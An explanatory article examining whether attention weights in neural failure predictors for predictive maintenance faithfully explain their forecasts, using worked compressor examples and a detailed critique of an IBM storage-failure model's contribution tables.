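# Attention weights as explanations of failure predictions: what domain experts can and cannot read from them

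## What does a failure predictor do, and where do its attention weights come from?

Predictive maintenance means forecasting a machine's condition so that its owner can repair it before it breaks down, but not long before it needs the work. Neural networks now do much of this forecasting. A failure predictor is a model that takes past events or sensor readings from a machine and estimates whether or when it will fail. Some failure predictors also return attention weights, which are numbers the network computes separately for each input. The network multiplies its internal representation of each event, time step or sensor by a weight, then adds the results. Developers often present these weights to engineers as the reasons for the prediction. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Cummins, Sommers and colleagues, 2024) reviews 102 articles that try to explain predictive maintenance models,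 on equipment from jet engines and hard drives to amusement park rides.

Suppose monitoring software warns a maintenance engineer that a gas compressor will probably fail within three days. Below the warning, a timeline of the past two weeks shows three coloured marks: a pale one on day 3 for high vibration, a darker one on day 11 for high discharge temperature, and the darkest on day 13 for low oil pressure. The engineer has to decide whether to stop the compressor and, if so, which part to open first. Whether the colours are a reason to start with the oil system depends on what the predictor computed and what the colours represent.

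### Two tasks, two kinds of input

The engineer's alarm predicts whether a failure will occur within a set period. Dória and Campos (2026), in *Understanding Online Failure Prediction in Linux Through Complementary Multi-View Explainability*, define this period by a lead time, which is the delay between the prediction and the start of the period, and a prediction window, which is the period's length. They set both to five seconds for operating-system crashes. For storage hardware, Giurgiu and Schumann (2019), in *Explainable Failure Predictions with RNN Classifiers based on Time Series Data*, used a window of three days. The failures to predict in a given log also depend on how "failure" is defined. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis with language models, points out that the term needs an operational definition, such as a crash, an outage or an incident ticket.

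The other common task is to estimate remaining useful life (RUL), which *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (Hamilton and Ali, 2025) defines as the time an asset will probably run before it needs repair or replacement. The estimate is given in hours or operating cycles. Training such a model requires histories that end in failure, which are scarce because owners rarely let equipment run until it breaks. Many researchers therefore use C-MAPSS, a NASA data set of simulated jet engines. Abdullah (2026), in *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model for Industrial RUL Prediction...*, trained a model on 100 of these engines. The target at each cycle is the number of cycles left, capped at 130 because wear early in an engine's life is negligible. The benchmark's scoring rule penalizes overestimates more heavily, with 6.39 points for a forecast 20 cycles too long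 and 3.66 for one 20 cycles too short.

Either task can start from an event log or from continuous sensor series. An event log is a list of dated entries at irregular intervals. A sensor series has a reading for every sensor at every time step. C-MAPSS has readings from 21 sensors per cycle, and the Linux data has 371 metrics per second. A series becomes a log once someone sets thresholds and records each crossing as an anomalous event, as was done for the compressor's timeline. This gives a short, readable display but discards the shape of the curve. The engineer can see that oil pressure crossed its threshold on day 13, but not whether it had been falling for a week.

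### The running summary

Many failure predictors contain a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a running summary forward. The summary, called the hidden state, is a list of numbers, often a hundred or more. At each step the network combines the new input xₜ with the previous hidden state hₜ₋₁ to get the next one:

hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

The function f stays the same at every step, and training sets the numbers inside it. The process is roughly like keeping a shift log in which each shift writes a new page from the previous page and the day's events, and only the latest page is kept. The most widely used variant, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), adds gates. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2023), a survey, describes three of them. The first multiplies the old contents of the memory to set how much of them remains,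 the second does the same for the new input, and the third controls how much of the memory reaches the hidden state.

By day 14, the vibration event of day 3 can affect the forecast only through whatever trace of it remains in the hidden state after repeated rewrites. No single number in the hidden state represents that event, so an engineer could not find the trace by inspecting the state.

Attention gives the network a more direct route from early inputs to the output, and it began as a way to improve accuracy. Translation networks of the early 2010s compressed each sentence into one vector of fixed length, and they translated long sentences poorly. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) instead kept the hidden state for every word and computed a separate weighted sum of these states for each word of the translation. They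 also plotted the weights and found that they agreed well with intuition about which French words correspond to which English words. The use of attention as an explanation grew out of plots like these.

### Scores, softmax, weighted sum

The computation has three steps. A small scoring network turns each representation into a single number, its score. In Abdullah's engine model, where the representations are hidden states, the score is

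eₜ = w₂ᵀ tanh(W₁hₜ + b)

with W₁, w₂ and b set in training. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

αₜ = exp(eₜ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

Finally, the network multiplies each representation by its weight and adds the results into one vector, c = Σₜ αₜhₜ, from which the remaining layers compute the forecast. Training adjusts the scoring network along with the rest of the model solely to reduce forecast error, with no labels showing which events mattered.

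Here is the calculation for the compressor, with invented numbers and with representations of only two numbers each.

| Event | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Representation | Weight × representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration, day 3 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (4, 0) | (0.360, 0) |
| Temperature, day 11 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (1, 1) | (0.245, 0.245) |
| Oil pressure, day 13 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.665) |
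| Sum | | 11.107 | 1.000 | | (0.605, 0.910) |

The timeline shows the fourth column, so the oil-pressure mark is the darkest. Suppose the final layer computes its failure score as twice the first number plus a tenth of the second. The total is 1.30. Vibration has the palest mark but supplies 0.72 of that total, more than half, while oil pressure supplies 0.07, about a twentieth. This can happen in a model that is working correctly, because a weight is one factor in a product and the display leaves out the other factors.

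Softmax also makes the weights add up to one, so each weight is a share of the total. If a fourth event with a score of 2 enters the log, the weight of the oil-pressure event drops from 0.665 to 0.40, although nothing about that event has changed. The weights of a healthy compressor also add up to one, so its timeline can show weights just as large as those of a failing compressor.

### What the weight multiplies

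Designers put attention in different places, and the same coloured mark then refers to different things.

Attention can sit before the recurrent network, on the representations of individual events, as in Giurgiu and Schumann's storage predictor. This is the most favourable case for a reader because each weight applies to one identifiable event, although the recurrent network still mixes the results afterwards. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) removed that later mixing in *RETAIN*, a model that predicts heart failure from patients' visits to the doctor. Its recurrent networks only generate the weights, and the weighted sum of visit representations goes straight to the output layer. Each diagnosis or drug therefore has an exact contribution, equal to a coefficient times the input value. The visit's attention weight is only one factor in that coefficient, and Choi and colleagues note that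 by itself it shows which visit was influential "but not why". Their formula also holds the weights fixed, whereas a real change to the record would change them too, since the network computes them from the record.

Attention can instead sit after the recurrent network, on its hidden states, as in Abdullah's model and the original translation network. A weight on day 13 then multiplies the network's running summary at day 13, which also carries traces of days 1 to 12. Bahdanau and colleagues state that each of their hidden states holds information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the nearby words. Their network, like Abdullah's, runs in both directions, so each state reflects later inputs as well as earlier ones. Abdullah offers the resulting heatmaps to maintenance engineers as a cycle-by-cycle explanation of each prediction. In the five engines he displays, the brightest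 cells fall on the last five to ten of 30 cycles. The heatmap does not show whether the forecast drew on what happened in those cycles or on older damage that the late hidden states still carried.

The Transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*, dispenses with recurrence and applies attention between all time steps at once. Each step yields three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The score between two steps is the dot product of one step's query with the other's key, divided by the square root of the vectors' length dₖ. With all the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

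softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The network multiplies the values by the weights, and repeats this in several parallel "heads" and several layers. With eight heads and six layers, as in the original encoder, a window of 30 time steps produces 43,200 weights. A display with one colour per time step can show only 30 values, so someone has to choose what to show. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, took the last layer of a small Transformer trained on the jet-engine data and kept only the weights for the final time step. Each time step in that model combines all the sensors, so the attention weights can indicate a time step but not a particular sensor.

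Stacking layers also makes attention weights harder to interpret. In the first layer each value comes from a single time step, but from the second layer on it comes from a mixture made by the previous layer. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, studied this in a six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn, measured how much the prediction changed, and compared the result with the attention weights. The average rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, 0.10 in the second and slightly negative in the third. When they multiplied the weights through all the layers to estimate how much of each original word reached the top, the correlation in the last layer rose from 0.29 to 0.71. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) describes the same mixing as a major limitation of displays of raw attention.

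### Three questions behind one glance

An engineer who looks at the dark mark on day 13 may be asking any of three things:

- What did the model's output depend on?
- What tends to precede failures?
- What caused this failure?

The answers can differ. Suppose a worn bearing is destroying the compressor. The wear makes the machine vibrate and heats the gas, but no sensor measures it directly, so it does not appear on the timeline. Vibration and temperature both tend to precede failures of this kind, but the model may use only temperature because vibration adds little once temperature is known. Cooling the gas would lower the temperature reading and might stop the alarm, but the compressor would still fail because the bearing would still be worn.

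Researchers have made these distinctions before in work on feature attribution, the general name for methods that score each part of an input by its importance to one prediction. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argued that an attribution can aim to describe the model or the data behind it, and that the right aim depends on the application. People easily confuse the two. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business-research papers that used two popular attribution tools and found that about 42.5% of them treated explanations of a model as evidence about the world.

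Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, distinguish whether a variable helps to predict an outcome from whether manipulating it would change the outcome. A consequence of the outcome can be an excellent predictor and have no effect on it. Low oil pressure, for example, would predict a compressor's failure without causing it if the failing compressor produces the low pressure. The *FADO* measure averages over many cases, so it does not identify the cause of a particular breakdown. High accuracy does not show that a model has identified causes either. Dória and Campos detected 91 to 94% of failures under workloads absent from the training data, but diagnostic accuracy was zero for a type of failure they had withheld from training.

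Attention weights are quantities inside the model, so they are more likely to explain the model's output than anything else, but researchers have disputed since 2019 whether they explain even that.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model's output depended on. It is plausible if it agrees with what a person expects, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that confusing the two is dangerous, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. It also argues that faithfulness comes in degrees, so a useful test should measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs.

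Asking experts whether an explanation looks right measures only its plausibility, because experts do not know what the model computed. If they did, they would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not prove that an explanation is accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system whose heatmaps highlight random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon trust the heatmaps that look sensible and do better at their task, even though every heatmap misrepresents how the model works.

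For the compressor, the dark mark on oil pressure is plausible because engineers know that machines with low oil pressure fail. This plausibility is a reason for care, because the engineer would probably accept the mark whether or not the forecast depended on oil pressure. A mark on the outdoor temperature would look absurd. But if it were faithful, it would be more useful to the engineer, who would learn that the alarm depends partly on the weather.

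## How does a predictor turn past events into a table of contributions?

The storage predictor that Giurgiu and Schumann built at IBM Research in Zurich comes with a table instead of a coloured timeline. The table lists a device's anomalous events over the past fourteen days and gives each kind of event a number, called its contribution. The work dates from 2019, and the researchers call their evaluation preliminary. But they include their equations and complete tables for two devices, so a reader can trace a score from the raw reading to the display and check the sums.

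### From readings to events

The readings came from more than 130 storage environments, each a hierarchy of nodes, ports, volumes and disks. Monitoring software recorded their performance indicators every five minutes during two fourteen-day periods, in May and June 2018. That gives 4,032 readings per indicator in each period.

In Giurgiu and Schumann's data, the storage indicators mostly jumped and fell back rather than drifting slowly out of their normal range. The researchers compared the indicators with synthetic curves built from healthy devices and found no significant lasting shift before a failure. They therefore fed the network only the spikes instead of the full indicator curves.

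Domain experts set a threshold for each of 15 indicators. The threshold for read response time, for example, was 30 milliseconds per operation. For peak backend write response time, which is the longest that a back-end storage resource took to respond to a write, it was ten seconds. Every reading above its threshold became an anomalous event with a type and a time. Of the 266,081 events, only 238 were peak backend write events, while tens of thousands were read response time events.

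This step discards the size of each spike as well as the shape of the curve. A read that takes 31 milliseconds and a read that takes three seconds produce the same event. Duration is recorded only as a number of events, so an indicator that stays above its threshold for three five-minute readings produces three events. If the final table lists three slow writes within fifteen minutes, they may be one spell of slow writing or slow writes on three different volumes.

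### From events to windows

The spikes came in bursts. Giurgiu and Schumann grouped each device's events into windows with a version of k-means clustering, which divides points into groups so that the squared distances to each group's mean are as small as possible. Because the points are times on a line, an algorithm can find the best grouping exactly. It also chooses the number of groups, using a statistical criterion that penalizes extra ones. For one device, it split a day's 90 events into three windows of 22, 47 and 21 events. Most devices had one to ten windows over the fourteen days, and a single window could hold as many as 1,500 events.

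The model ignores the order of events within a window because the researchers did not want to assume that an earlier spike in a burst had caused a later one.

### Six equations

The network needs one vector per window. It starts from an embedding for each event type, which is a list of numbers that training adjusts. If event type n occurs xₙ times in a window and has the embedding vₙ, the simplest summary of the window is

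w = Σₙ xₙvₙ  (1)

With this formula, an event type that occurs ten times has ten times the weight of one that occurs once, regardless of the event types or the age of the window. Giurgiu and Schumann made two changes, both adapted from models that use patient records to describe how an illness progresses.

They first added attention inside the window. For each event type n, the network computes a set of weights αₙₘ over all the event types m in the same window, using queries, keys and a softmax as in the Transformer. It then replaces the embedding of n with a blend:

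cₙ = Σₘ αₙₘvₘ  (2)

A slow write that coincides with a peak backend write therefore enters the model differently from a slow write on its own.

Their other addition was an age factor:

Iₙ(Δ) = S(θₙ − σₙΔ)  (3)

Here S is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and Δ is the time from the window to the end of the three-day prediction period. Training sets a starting level θₙ and a rate of change σₙ for each event type, and older events normally end up with less weight. Putting the parts together gives the vector for a window:

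w = Σₙ xₙIₙ(Δ)cₙ  (4)

An LSTM, the recurrent network described earlier, then reads the window vectors in chronological order. The final layer turns its last hidden state h into a failure probability:

ŷ = S(Wh + b)  (5)

The contributions come from rearranging equation 4. Substituting equation 2 and collecting everything that multiplies the same embedding gives

w = Σₘ (Σₙ xₙIₙ(Δ)αₙₘ) vₘ  (6)

The network multiplies the embedding of event type m by the number in brackets, and the score beside that event is based on this number. The number combines counts, ages and attention weights, so an engineer who reads the table as a list of attention weights misreads it.

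### Reading the table for one device

The main example is a device that the model gave a failure probability of 0.87. It did fail within three days, by the researchers' definition. The device had 69 anomalous events in 15 windows. These are the last five windows, with a column added for the score per event.

| Window | Start | Event | Count | Score | Score per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Day 8, 22:57 | Read transfer size | 5 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
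| 11 | Day 8, 22:57 | Write transfer size | 4 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 12 | Day 9, 23:12 | Read response time | 3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 13 | Day 11, 20:28 | Write response time | 4 | 0.18 | 0.045 |
| 14 | Day 13, 04:08 | Read response time | 4 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 14 | Day 13, 04:08 | Write response time | 2 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 15 | Day 14, 22:59 | Read response time | 3 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 15 | Day 14, 22:59 | Peak backend write response time | 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
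| 15 | Day 14, 22:59 | Write response time | 3 | 0.63 | 0.21 |

Giurgiu and Schumann interpret the table to mean that slow writes already point to declining performance and, combined with peak backend write events, indicate an approaching failure. The model has learned this association and that slow reads matter much less. This makes sense as storage engineering, and an engineer with this table would probably look at the backend write path first.

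The 0.80 in the last window is the total for two events with 0.40 each. It does not mean 80%, or most of the 0.87 failure probability shown above the table. The nine rows above add up to 2.44, and the ten earlier windows bring the total to about 2.65, about three times the probability they are supposed to explain. Peak backend write response time has 30% of that total. Ordinary write response time has more, 1.15 or 43%, but its score is spread over three rows, none of which is the largest.

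Equation 6 shows why the scores have no inherent upper limit. The attention weights of each event type add up to one, so they cancel out in the sum of the brackets over a whole window. This leaves Σₙ xₙIₙ(Δ), the number of events in the window with each event discounted for its age. Attention can move credit between event types within a window, but it does not change the window's total. A window with a thousand recent events could have a total in the hundreds.

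Eight of this device's 15 windows, including windows 12 and 13, contain only one type of event. A softmax over a single item always gives 1, so attention does not redistribute credit among event types in those windows, and the scores are a count multiplied by an age factor.

### Two formulas for one score

The tables also appear to use a different formula from equation 6, whose bracket includes the counts of all the event types in the window. In the text below the equation, Giurgiu and Schumann describe the contribution without those counts, as Σₙ Iₙ(Δ)αₙₘ, and treat frequency as a separate factor. The tables seem to multiply this shorter sum by the event's own count, since Giurgiu and Schumann quote 0.04, 0.4 and 0.21 as the scores of single events in window 15. The two formulas agree when every event type in a window occurs equally often, but otherwise they can differ a lot.

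In an invented example, a window contains one slow write and ten slow reads. The age factor is 0.4 for the write and 0.1 for the reads. The write's attention weights are 0.5 on each of the two types, and the reads' weights are 0.8 on the write and 0.2 on the reads.

| Event | Number that multiplies the embedding | Score by the tables' apparent formula |
|---|---|---|
| Slow write (1) | 1 × 0.4 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 1.00 | 1 × (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.28 |
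| Slow reads (10) | 1 × 0.4 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.40 | 10 × (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 2.20 |

The network gives the write's embedding 2.5 times as much weight as the reads' embedding, but the display ranks the reads far above the write. How often this reversal happens in real windows is unknown. In window 15 of the failing device, the counts are 3, 2 and 3, so the two formulas should give similar results, but the counts could easily be very uneven in windows with hundreds of events.

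The example also shows how much a score depends on an event's neighbours. If the window held one slow read instead of ten, the number that multiplies the write's embedding would be 0.28 instead of 1.00, even though the write is the same. Under the tables' apparent formula, the number of reads doesn't affect the write's score, but the presence of reads and their age factor still do. When an engineer compares the scores of a slow write on Monday and a slow write on Thursday, the result therefore depends on the other events in each burst as much as on the writes.

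The same difficulty arises with other kinds of event logs. *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring* (2026), which studies models that predict the outcome of business processes, argues that scores for single events are of limited use to practitioners because the effect of an activity often depends on its context. It assigns scores to segments of the log instead. The storage predictor already divides its log into bursts, so one score per burst would have been easy to produce, but the engineer would learn less from it about which component to open.

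### What the score leaves out

The factors in a contribution score (the counts, the sigmoid and the softmax weights) are all zero or positive, so the score cannot show whether an event pushed the forecast towards failure or away from it.

This is easy to overlook for the failing device, because an engineer naturally reads high scores as evidence of failure. The other complete table, for a device that had a failure probability of 0.23 and stayed healthy, is harder to interpret. That device had 22 events in seven windows, with scores that add up to roughly 0.15. The largest single score, 0.05, belongs to two read transfer size events on day 11. The table doesn't show whether those events raised the probability to 0.23 from something lower, or were typical of a healthy device under heavy load and lowered it.

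The missing information is in the embedding. The network multiplies the score by the vector vₘ, whose direction determines how the event affects the rest of the calculation. The vector's length also matters, as it did for the vibration event in the compressor example.

The LSTM comes after the scores, and equation 6 does not include the hidden state, the other windows or the final probability. After training, the scores for window 15 depend only on the types, counts and time of the events in that window. If the LSTM's gates shut out window 15 completely, the table would still show 0.80 for peak backend write response time. Replacing the LSTM with one that gave the device a failure probability of 0.13 would not change any scores either.

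Training adjusted the attention weights, the age factors and the LSTM together to reduce the prediction error, so event types that helped the LSTM probably tended to receive higher scores. This is a reason to expect some relation between scores and forecasts across many devices. But for the one device on the engineer's screen, the table describes only what went into the LSTM and doesn't show how the LSTM used it.

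### Scores with a sign

A different design avoids most of these problems. Choi and colleagues had published theirs three years earlier, and Giurgiu and Schumann cite it. In RETAIN, the heart-failure model in which recurrent networks only produce the weights, the contribution of medical code k at visit j is

ωⱼₖ = αⱼ W(βⱼ ⊙ eₖ) xⱼₖ

The first factor, αⱼ, is the attention weight of the visit, and xⱼₖ is 1 if the code appears in that visit and 0 otherwise. The middle part, which has no counterpart in the storage predictor's score, contains the code's embedding eₖ, a second set of attention weights βⱼ that multiplies the embedding entry by entry (⊙), and the output layer's weights W. A contribution can be positive or negative because the entries of βⱼ lie between −1 and 1, and those of eₖ and W can also be negative. Because no recurrent layer follows the weighted sum, the contributions and a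 constant add up exactly to the number that the sigmoid turns into a risk.

Choi and colleagues demonstrated this on one patient with several heart conditions and a predicted risk of 0.2474. When they added two drugs for an irregular heartbeat to the record, the drugs received negative contributions and the risk fell to 0.2165. Before the sigmoid is applied, that is a drop from −1.11 to −1.29 in the sum of the contributions and the constant. Part of that drop came from two of the heart conditions at the last visit, whose positive contributions shrank because the longer record changed the weights. A reader can see both effects in the display, whereas the storage table would have shown the drugs with small positive numbers.

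RETAIN was almost exactly as accurate as an ordinary two-layer recurrent network on that task. Choi and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who develops heart failure above a random patient who does not. It was 0.8705 for RETAIN and 0.8706 for the ordinary network. The same design might lose more accuracy on storage data, where interactions between successive bursts may matter. Giurgiu and Schumann report no such comparison.

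A negative score can mean different things in different models. *Walk the Talk* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that detects anomalies in the logs of large computer systems. The model computes a positive and a negative set of attention values and subtracts one from the other. A negative score marks an event as unlikely to be the root cause of the anomaly, while the size of the score still indicates how important the event is. In RETAIN, a negative score means that the item lowered the predicted risk. An engineer looking at a negative score would need to know which convention applies.

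### How accurate was the predictor?

The neural network predicted messages in which the storage system's own software forecast a failure, rather than failures themselves. Giurgiu and Schumann collected the incident messages from the three days after each fourteen-day period, of which 87% were informational, 9% were warnings and 4% were errors. They kept only the errors with the phrase "the device or drive is likely to fail soon". Anticipating these messages is useful, but the spikes that receive high scores may be the ones that trigger the software's rule, which are not necessarily the ones that best indicate physical damage.

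There was one such case for every 32 without. The researchers trained on a random 80% of the data and used the rest for validation and testing. They compared three models: a random forest, which averages many decision trees; a plain LSTM that uses equation 1; and the full model. They reported precision (P), the share of alarms that are correct, and the F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of failures that the model catches. They did not report recall, but it equals F1 × P / (2P − F1).

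| Model | Precision | F1 | Recall (derived) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| LSTM | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| LSTM with attention | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

In a group of 3,300 devices, 100 of which will produce the failure message, the full model would raise about 70 alarms. Around 20 would be correct and 50 false, and 80 of the 100 failures would arrive without any alarm. An alarm picked at random would be right 3% of the time, so the model's precision of 0.29 is a nearly tenfold improvement. The model would also raise a false alarm for fewer than one in fifty healthy devices. This could be useful to a team that wants a short list of devices to inspect.

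The comparison with the plain LSTM supports only a weak claim. Giurgiu and Schumann wanted to show that adding explanations did not reduce accuracy, and their figures are consistent with that. They describe the full model as slightly better, but a difference of 0.01 means very little on this data. They mention hundreds of incidents, fewer than 2% of which were failures. If "hundreds" means fewer than a thousand, the entire data set had fewer than 20 failures, and the held-out fifth had about four at most. One alarm more or less would change the precision by several points. The two models also differ in attention and the age factor, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of attention even with far more data.

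The evidence for the explanations consists of three devices, which the researchers chose from the model's correct predictions (one alarm and two all-clears). But an engineer will mostly see the table after an alarm, and about seven in ten alarms were false. The paper contains no table for a false alarm, which would be the most informative kind. Low or scattered scores would help an engineer recognize a false alarm, but the same recent cluster of slow writes would make the wrong forecast more convincing. There is some reason to fear the second outcome, because Equation 6 gives high scores to a recent burst of the right event types whether or not the device is about to fail.

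No storage engineer took part in a test either, and Giurgiu and Schumann did not ask anyone to use the table. They write that its many near-zero scores help domain experts by directing attention to a few events, which is a reasonable expectation for a table with 25 rows.

### Failure predictors since 2025

Some newer predictors raise far fewer false alarms. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes a system at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, that predicts faults in the graphics processors of its computing clusters. In production, its alerts for one type of fault had a precision of 0.800 under a two-day confirmation protocol. The system filters out isolated spikes and suppresses repeated warnings rather than turning every high probability into an alert, because operators do not act on each window's score.

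Other results are closer to those of 2019. *Transformer-based Analysis of Vehicle CAN Bus Data for Predictive Maintenance*, a 2026 case study of commercial vehicles by Yassine, Zorzan and colleagues, reports a precision of 0.351 for an engine-cooling fault. Recall was 0.986, compared with 0.20 for the storage predictor, so the vehicle predictor caught nearly all the faults but raised about two false alarms for each correct one. The researchers tested it only on vehicles that had the fault at some point, which makes the task easier than monitoring a whole fleet.

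Dória and Campos kept false alarms below 1% in their Linux experiments. That figure is a share of healthy cases, so it can't be compared directly with precision. With one failure for every 32 healthy cases, a detection rate of 92% and a false-alarm rate of 1% would give a precision of about 0.74. For explanation, they combined several analyses other than attention, including readable diagnostic rules and a test of which subsystem's changes tend to come before another's.

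Researchers have nevertheless continued to show attention weights to experts, a practice that was already familiar outside maintenance by 2021. In *Building Interpretable Models for Business Process Prediction*, Wickramanayake, He and colleagues (2021) trained LSTMs to predict the next step in processes such as loan applications, and took a higher attention value to mean that an event was more influential. They tested the plausibility of the results by checking them against knowledge of the process.

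The closest recent parallel to the storage table comes from the car industry. In *Transforming Vehicle Diagnostics*, Math and Lienhart (2026) used a Transformer to sort sequences of trouble codes into 360 error patterns defined by domain experts, such as battery ageing. A typical sequence has about 150 codes from the last 30 days and 300 kilometres of driving, along with more than 2,000 readings such as temperature, voltage and speed. Adding those readings raised the F1 score, averaged over vehicles, from 0.55 for a comparable model without them to 0.64. The model classifies a pattern after it has occurred, so it is more a diagnostic tool than a failure predictor, but it uses attention in the same way. They conclude that experts can understand the predictions by interpreting attention scores, and can also verify or derive rules for new error patterns.

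Math and Lienhart support this with one randomly chosen vehicle that had a battery fault. In the last layer they found an attention head that concentrated on voltage readings, and when they plotted its attention beside the voltage, the two moved together at several points. They acknowledge that the heads differ and that some of the others showed a smooth decline or just noise. With enough heads, it is not very surprising that one tracks voltage in a car with a battery problem. The weights also connect trouble codes to sensor readings, and the model takes several further steps before it predicts an error pattern. The storage predictor at least had a formula that tied each score to a window vector. Math and Lienhart do not report testing the display with the experts it is meant for.

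*Attention-based Deep Survival Analysis for ALICE O2 Facilities* makes a similar claim for computers that process data from a particle-physics experiment. Its model combines an LSTM with attention to predict memory failures from the logs of 201 machines. According to the abstract, the attention mechanism identifies patterns of memory stress and provides "actionable insights for predictive maintenance". Yassine and colleagues are more cautious and list explanations for operators, based on attention over time, as future work.

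The clearest warning again comes from storage disks. In the single-author preprint *Hybrid Deep Learning for Fail Slow Disk Detection in the FSA Benchmark*, Ludolf (2025) trained a network with an LSTM and attention to recognize disks that slow down before they fail. On the test data, its recall was 1.000, and its precision and accuracy were both 0.021. This combination is possible only if the model raised an alarm for practically every window. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.543, where 0.5 is chance.

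The attention maps look reasonable nonetheless. They give more weight to latency than to throughput, as storage engineers expect, and emphasize certain moments within each five-minute window. Ludolf acknowledges the many false alarms but takes the maps as confirmation that the model is "systematically focusing on interpretable patterns". It may be, but a model that always raises the alarm can still have tidy attention weights, and an operator cannot learn from any pattern in them why this disk and the next one both got an alarm. The study's plan included showing the maps to storage experts, but the results section reports no such review.

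## Do the weights discover that recent events matter, or assume it?

The darkest mark on the compressor's timeline is the latest one. Similarly, the storage table has its highest scores in the last window, and Abdullah's engine heatmaps are brightest at the right-hand edge. A model can produce this pattern without learning anything about machines, either because its designer wrote a preference for recent events into the formula or because that type of network favours recent inputs. An engineer will probably still find the pattern convincing, since machines tend to get worse before they fail.

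### A decline written into the formula

The storage predictor's age factor is S(θ − σΔ), where Δ is the time from an event to the end of the three-day prediction period. If θ = 2 and σ = 0.5 per day, an event at the end of the two weeks of data (Δ = 3) has a factor of S(0.5), or about 0.62. An event at the start of day 2 (Δ = 16) has a factor of S(−6), or about 0.002. About 250 slow writes at the start of day 2 would therefore count as much as one at the end of day 14.

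Giurgiu and Schumann justify the formula by stating that events further in the past contribute less, but in discussing their results they write that the model "learns" that the weights of slow reads decrease with distance. Both descriptions are partly true. Training sets both numbers, and the formula doesn't force σ to be positive. The formula comes from a 2018 medical model in *Interpretable Representation Learning for Healthcare via Capturing Disease Progression through Time*, where Bai, Zhang and colleagues deliberately allowed a negative slope. Training produced a negative slope for congestive heart failure, so that diagnosis gains influence as it ages, while the influence of influenza drops to almost nothing within 20 days. These curves are partly findings, because training could have produced others.

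The formula still limits what training can find. The factor can only rise, only fall or stay flat as an event ages, so it cannot represent a kind of event that is most dangerous a week after it happens. The starting values also matter. Bai and colleagues began training with θ = 1 and a slope of 0.1 per day, so before any training the factor was 0.67 at three days and 0.35 at 16. Giurgiu and Schumann report neither their starting values nor their final ones. With so few failures in their data, training may not have moved the slopes of the rarer event types far.

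Some rows of the storage table show the age factor directly. In windows with only one type of event, the score per event is just the age factor. For slow reads on the failing device, this gives 0.0075 and 0.01 on day 5 and 0.02 on day 9. An engineer might think that slow reads were becoming more serious on this device, but the three numbers are points on a curve that should be the same for every device. (The tables do not quite fit even this. On the healthy device, slow reads on day 6 score less than 0.005 each, which is lower than the older ones on day 5 of the failing device. Perhaps the researchers trained separate models for May and June.)

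Giurgiu and Schumann use a third device, with a failure probability of 0.31, to show that timing affects the prediction. This device had two peak backend write events on day 2 and two more on day 5, with total scores of 0.05 and 0.06. The failing device's two events on day 14 scored 0.80. But the window on day 5 contained nothing else, so its score is low because of the formula and isn't evidence that the formula is right.

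A built-in preference for recent data may still be good engineering. Hegazy, Mahoney and Erichson (2025), in *Recency Biased Causal Attention for Time-series Forecasting*, added one to a Transformer and got the best result in 46 of 56 comparisons on standard forecasting data. The modified model did worse on road traffic, which is highly periodic, so whether the assumption helps depends on the system. Models of irregular event data also commonly combine attention with a decay function. A survey by Das, Adams and colleagues (2026), *Time-Aware and Power-Law Retention Gating Mechanisms in LSTMs*, describes one such model, ATTAIN, as a way to trace predictions back to past events. To interpret ATTAIN's scores, a reader would need to know how much of each score comes from the decay function.

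### Why the storage researchers rejected LIME

Before building their own model, Giurgiu and Schumann tried LIME, a general explanation method, on a classifier that read the raw indicator curves. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, here by changing slices of the curves, and records the classifier's output for each. It then fits a linear model to those outputs and uses the coefficients as importance scores for the slices.

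For one device that failed, LIME ranked the highest jumps in read response time as most important, though they occurred 12 days before the failure. Giurgiu and Schumann object that this is "completely opposite to how a system behaves", because recent spikes should have more impact.

This objection is about plausibility. LIME was supposed to describe the classifier, which may have relied on those early jumps. If so, LIME correctly exposed either a flaw in the classifier or an early sign of trouble that the researchers did not expect. They could have checked this by flattening the jumps and rerunning the classifier, but they report no such test. They also do not report how often failures in their data followed old spikes rather than recent ones, which would have tested their belief about storage systems. Some faults do develop slowly; for example, a pressure surge could crack a compressor valve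 that breaks two weeks later.

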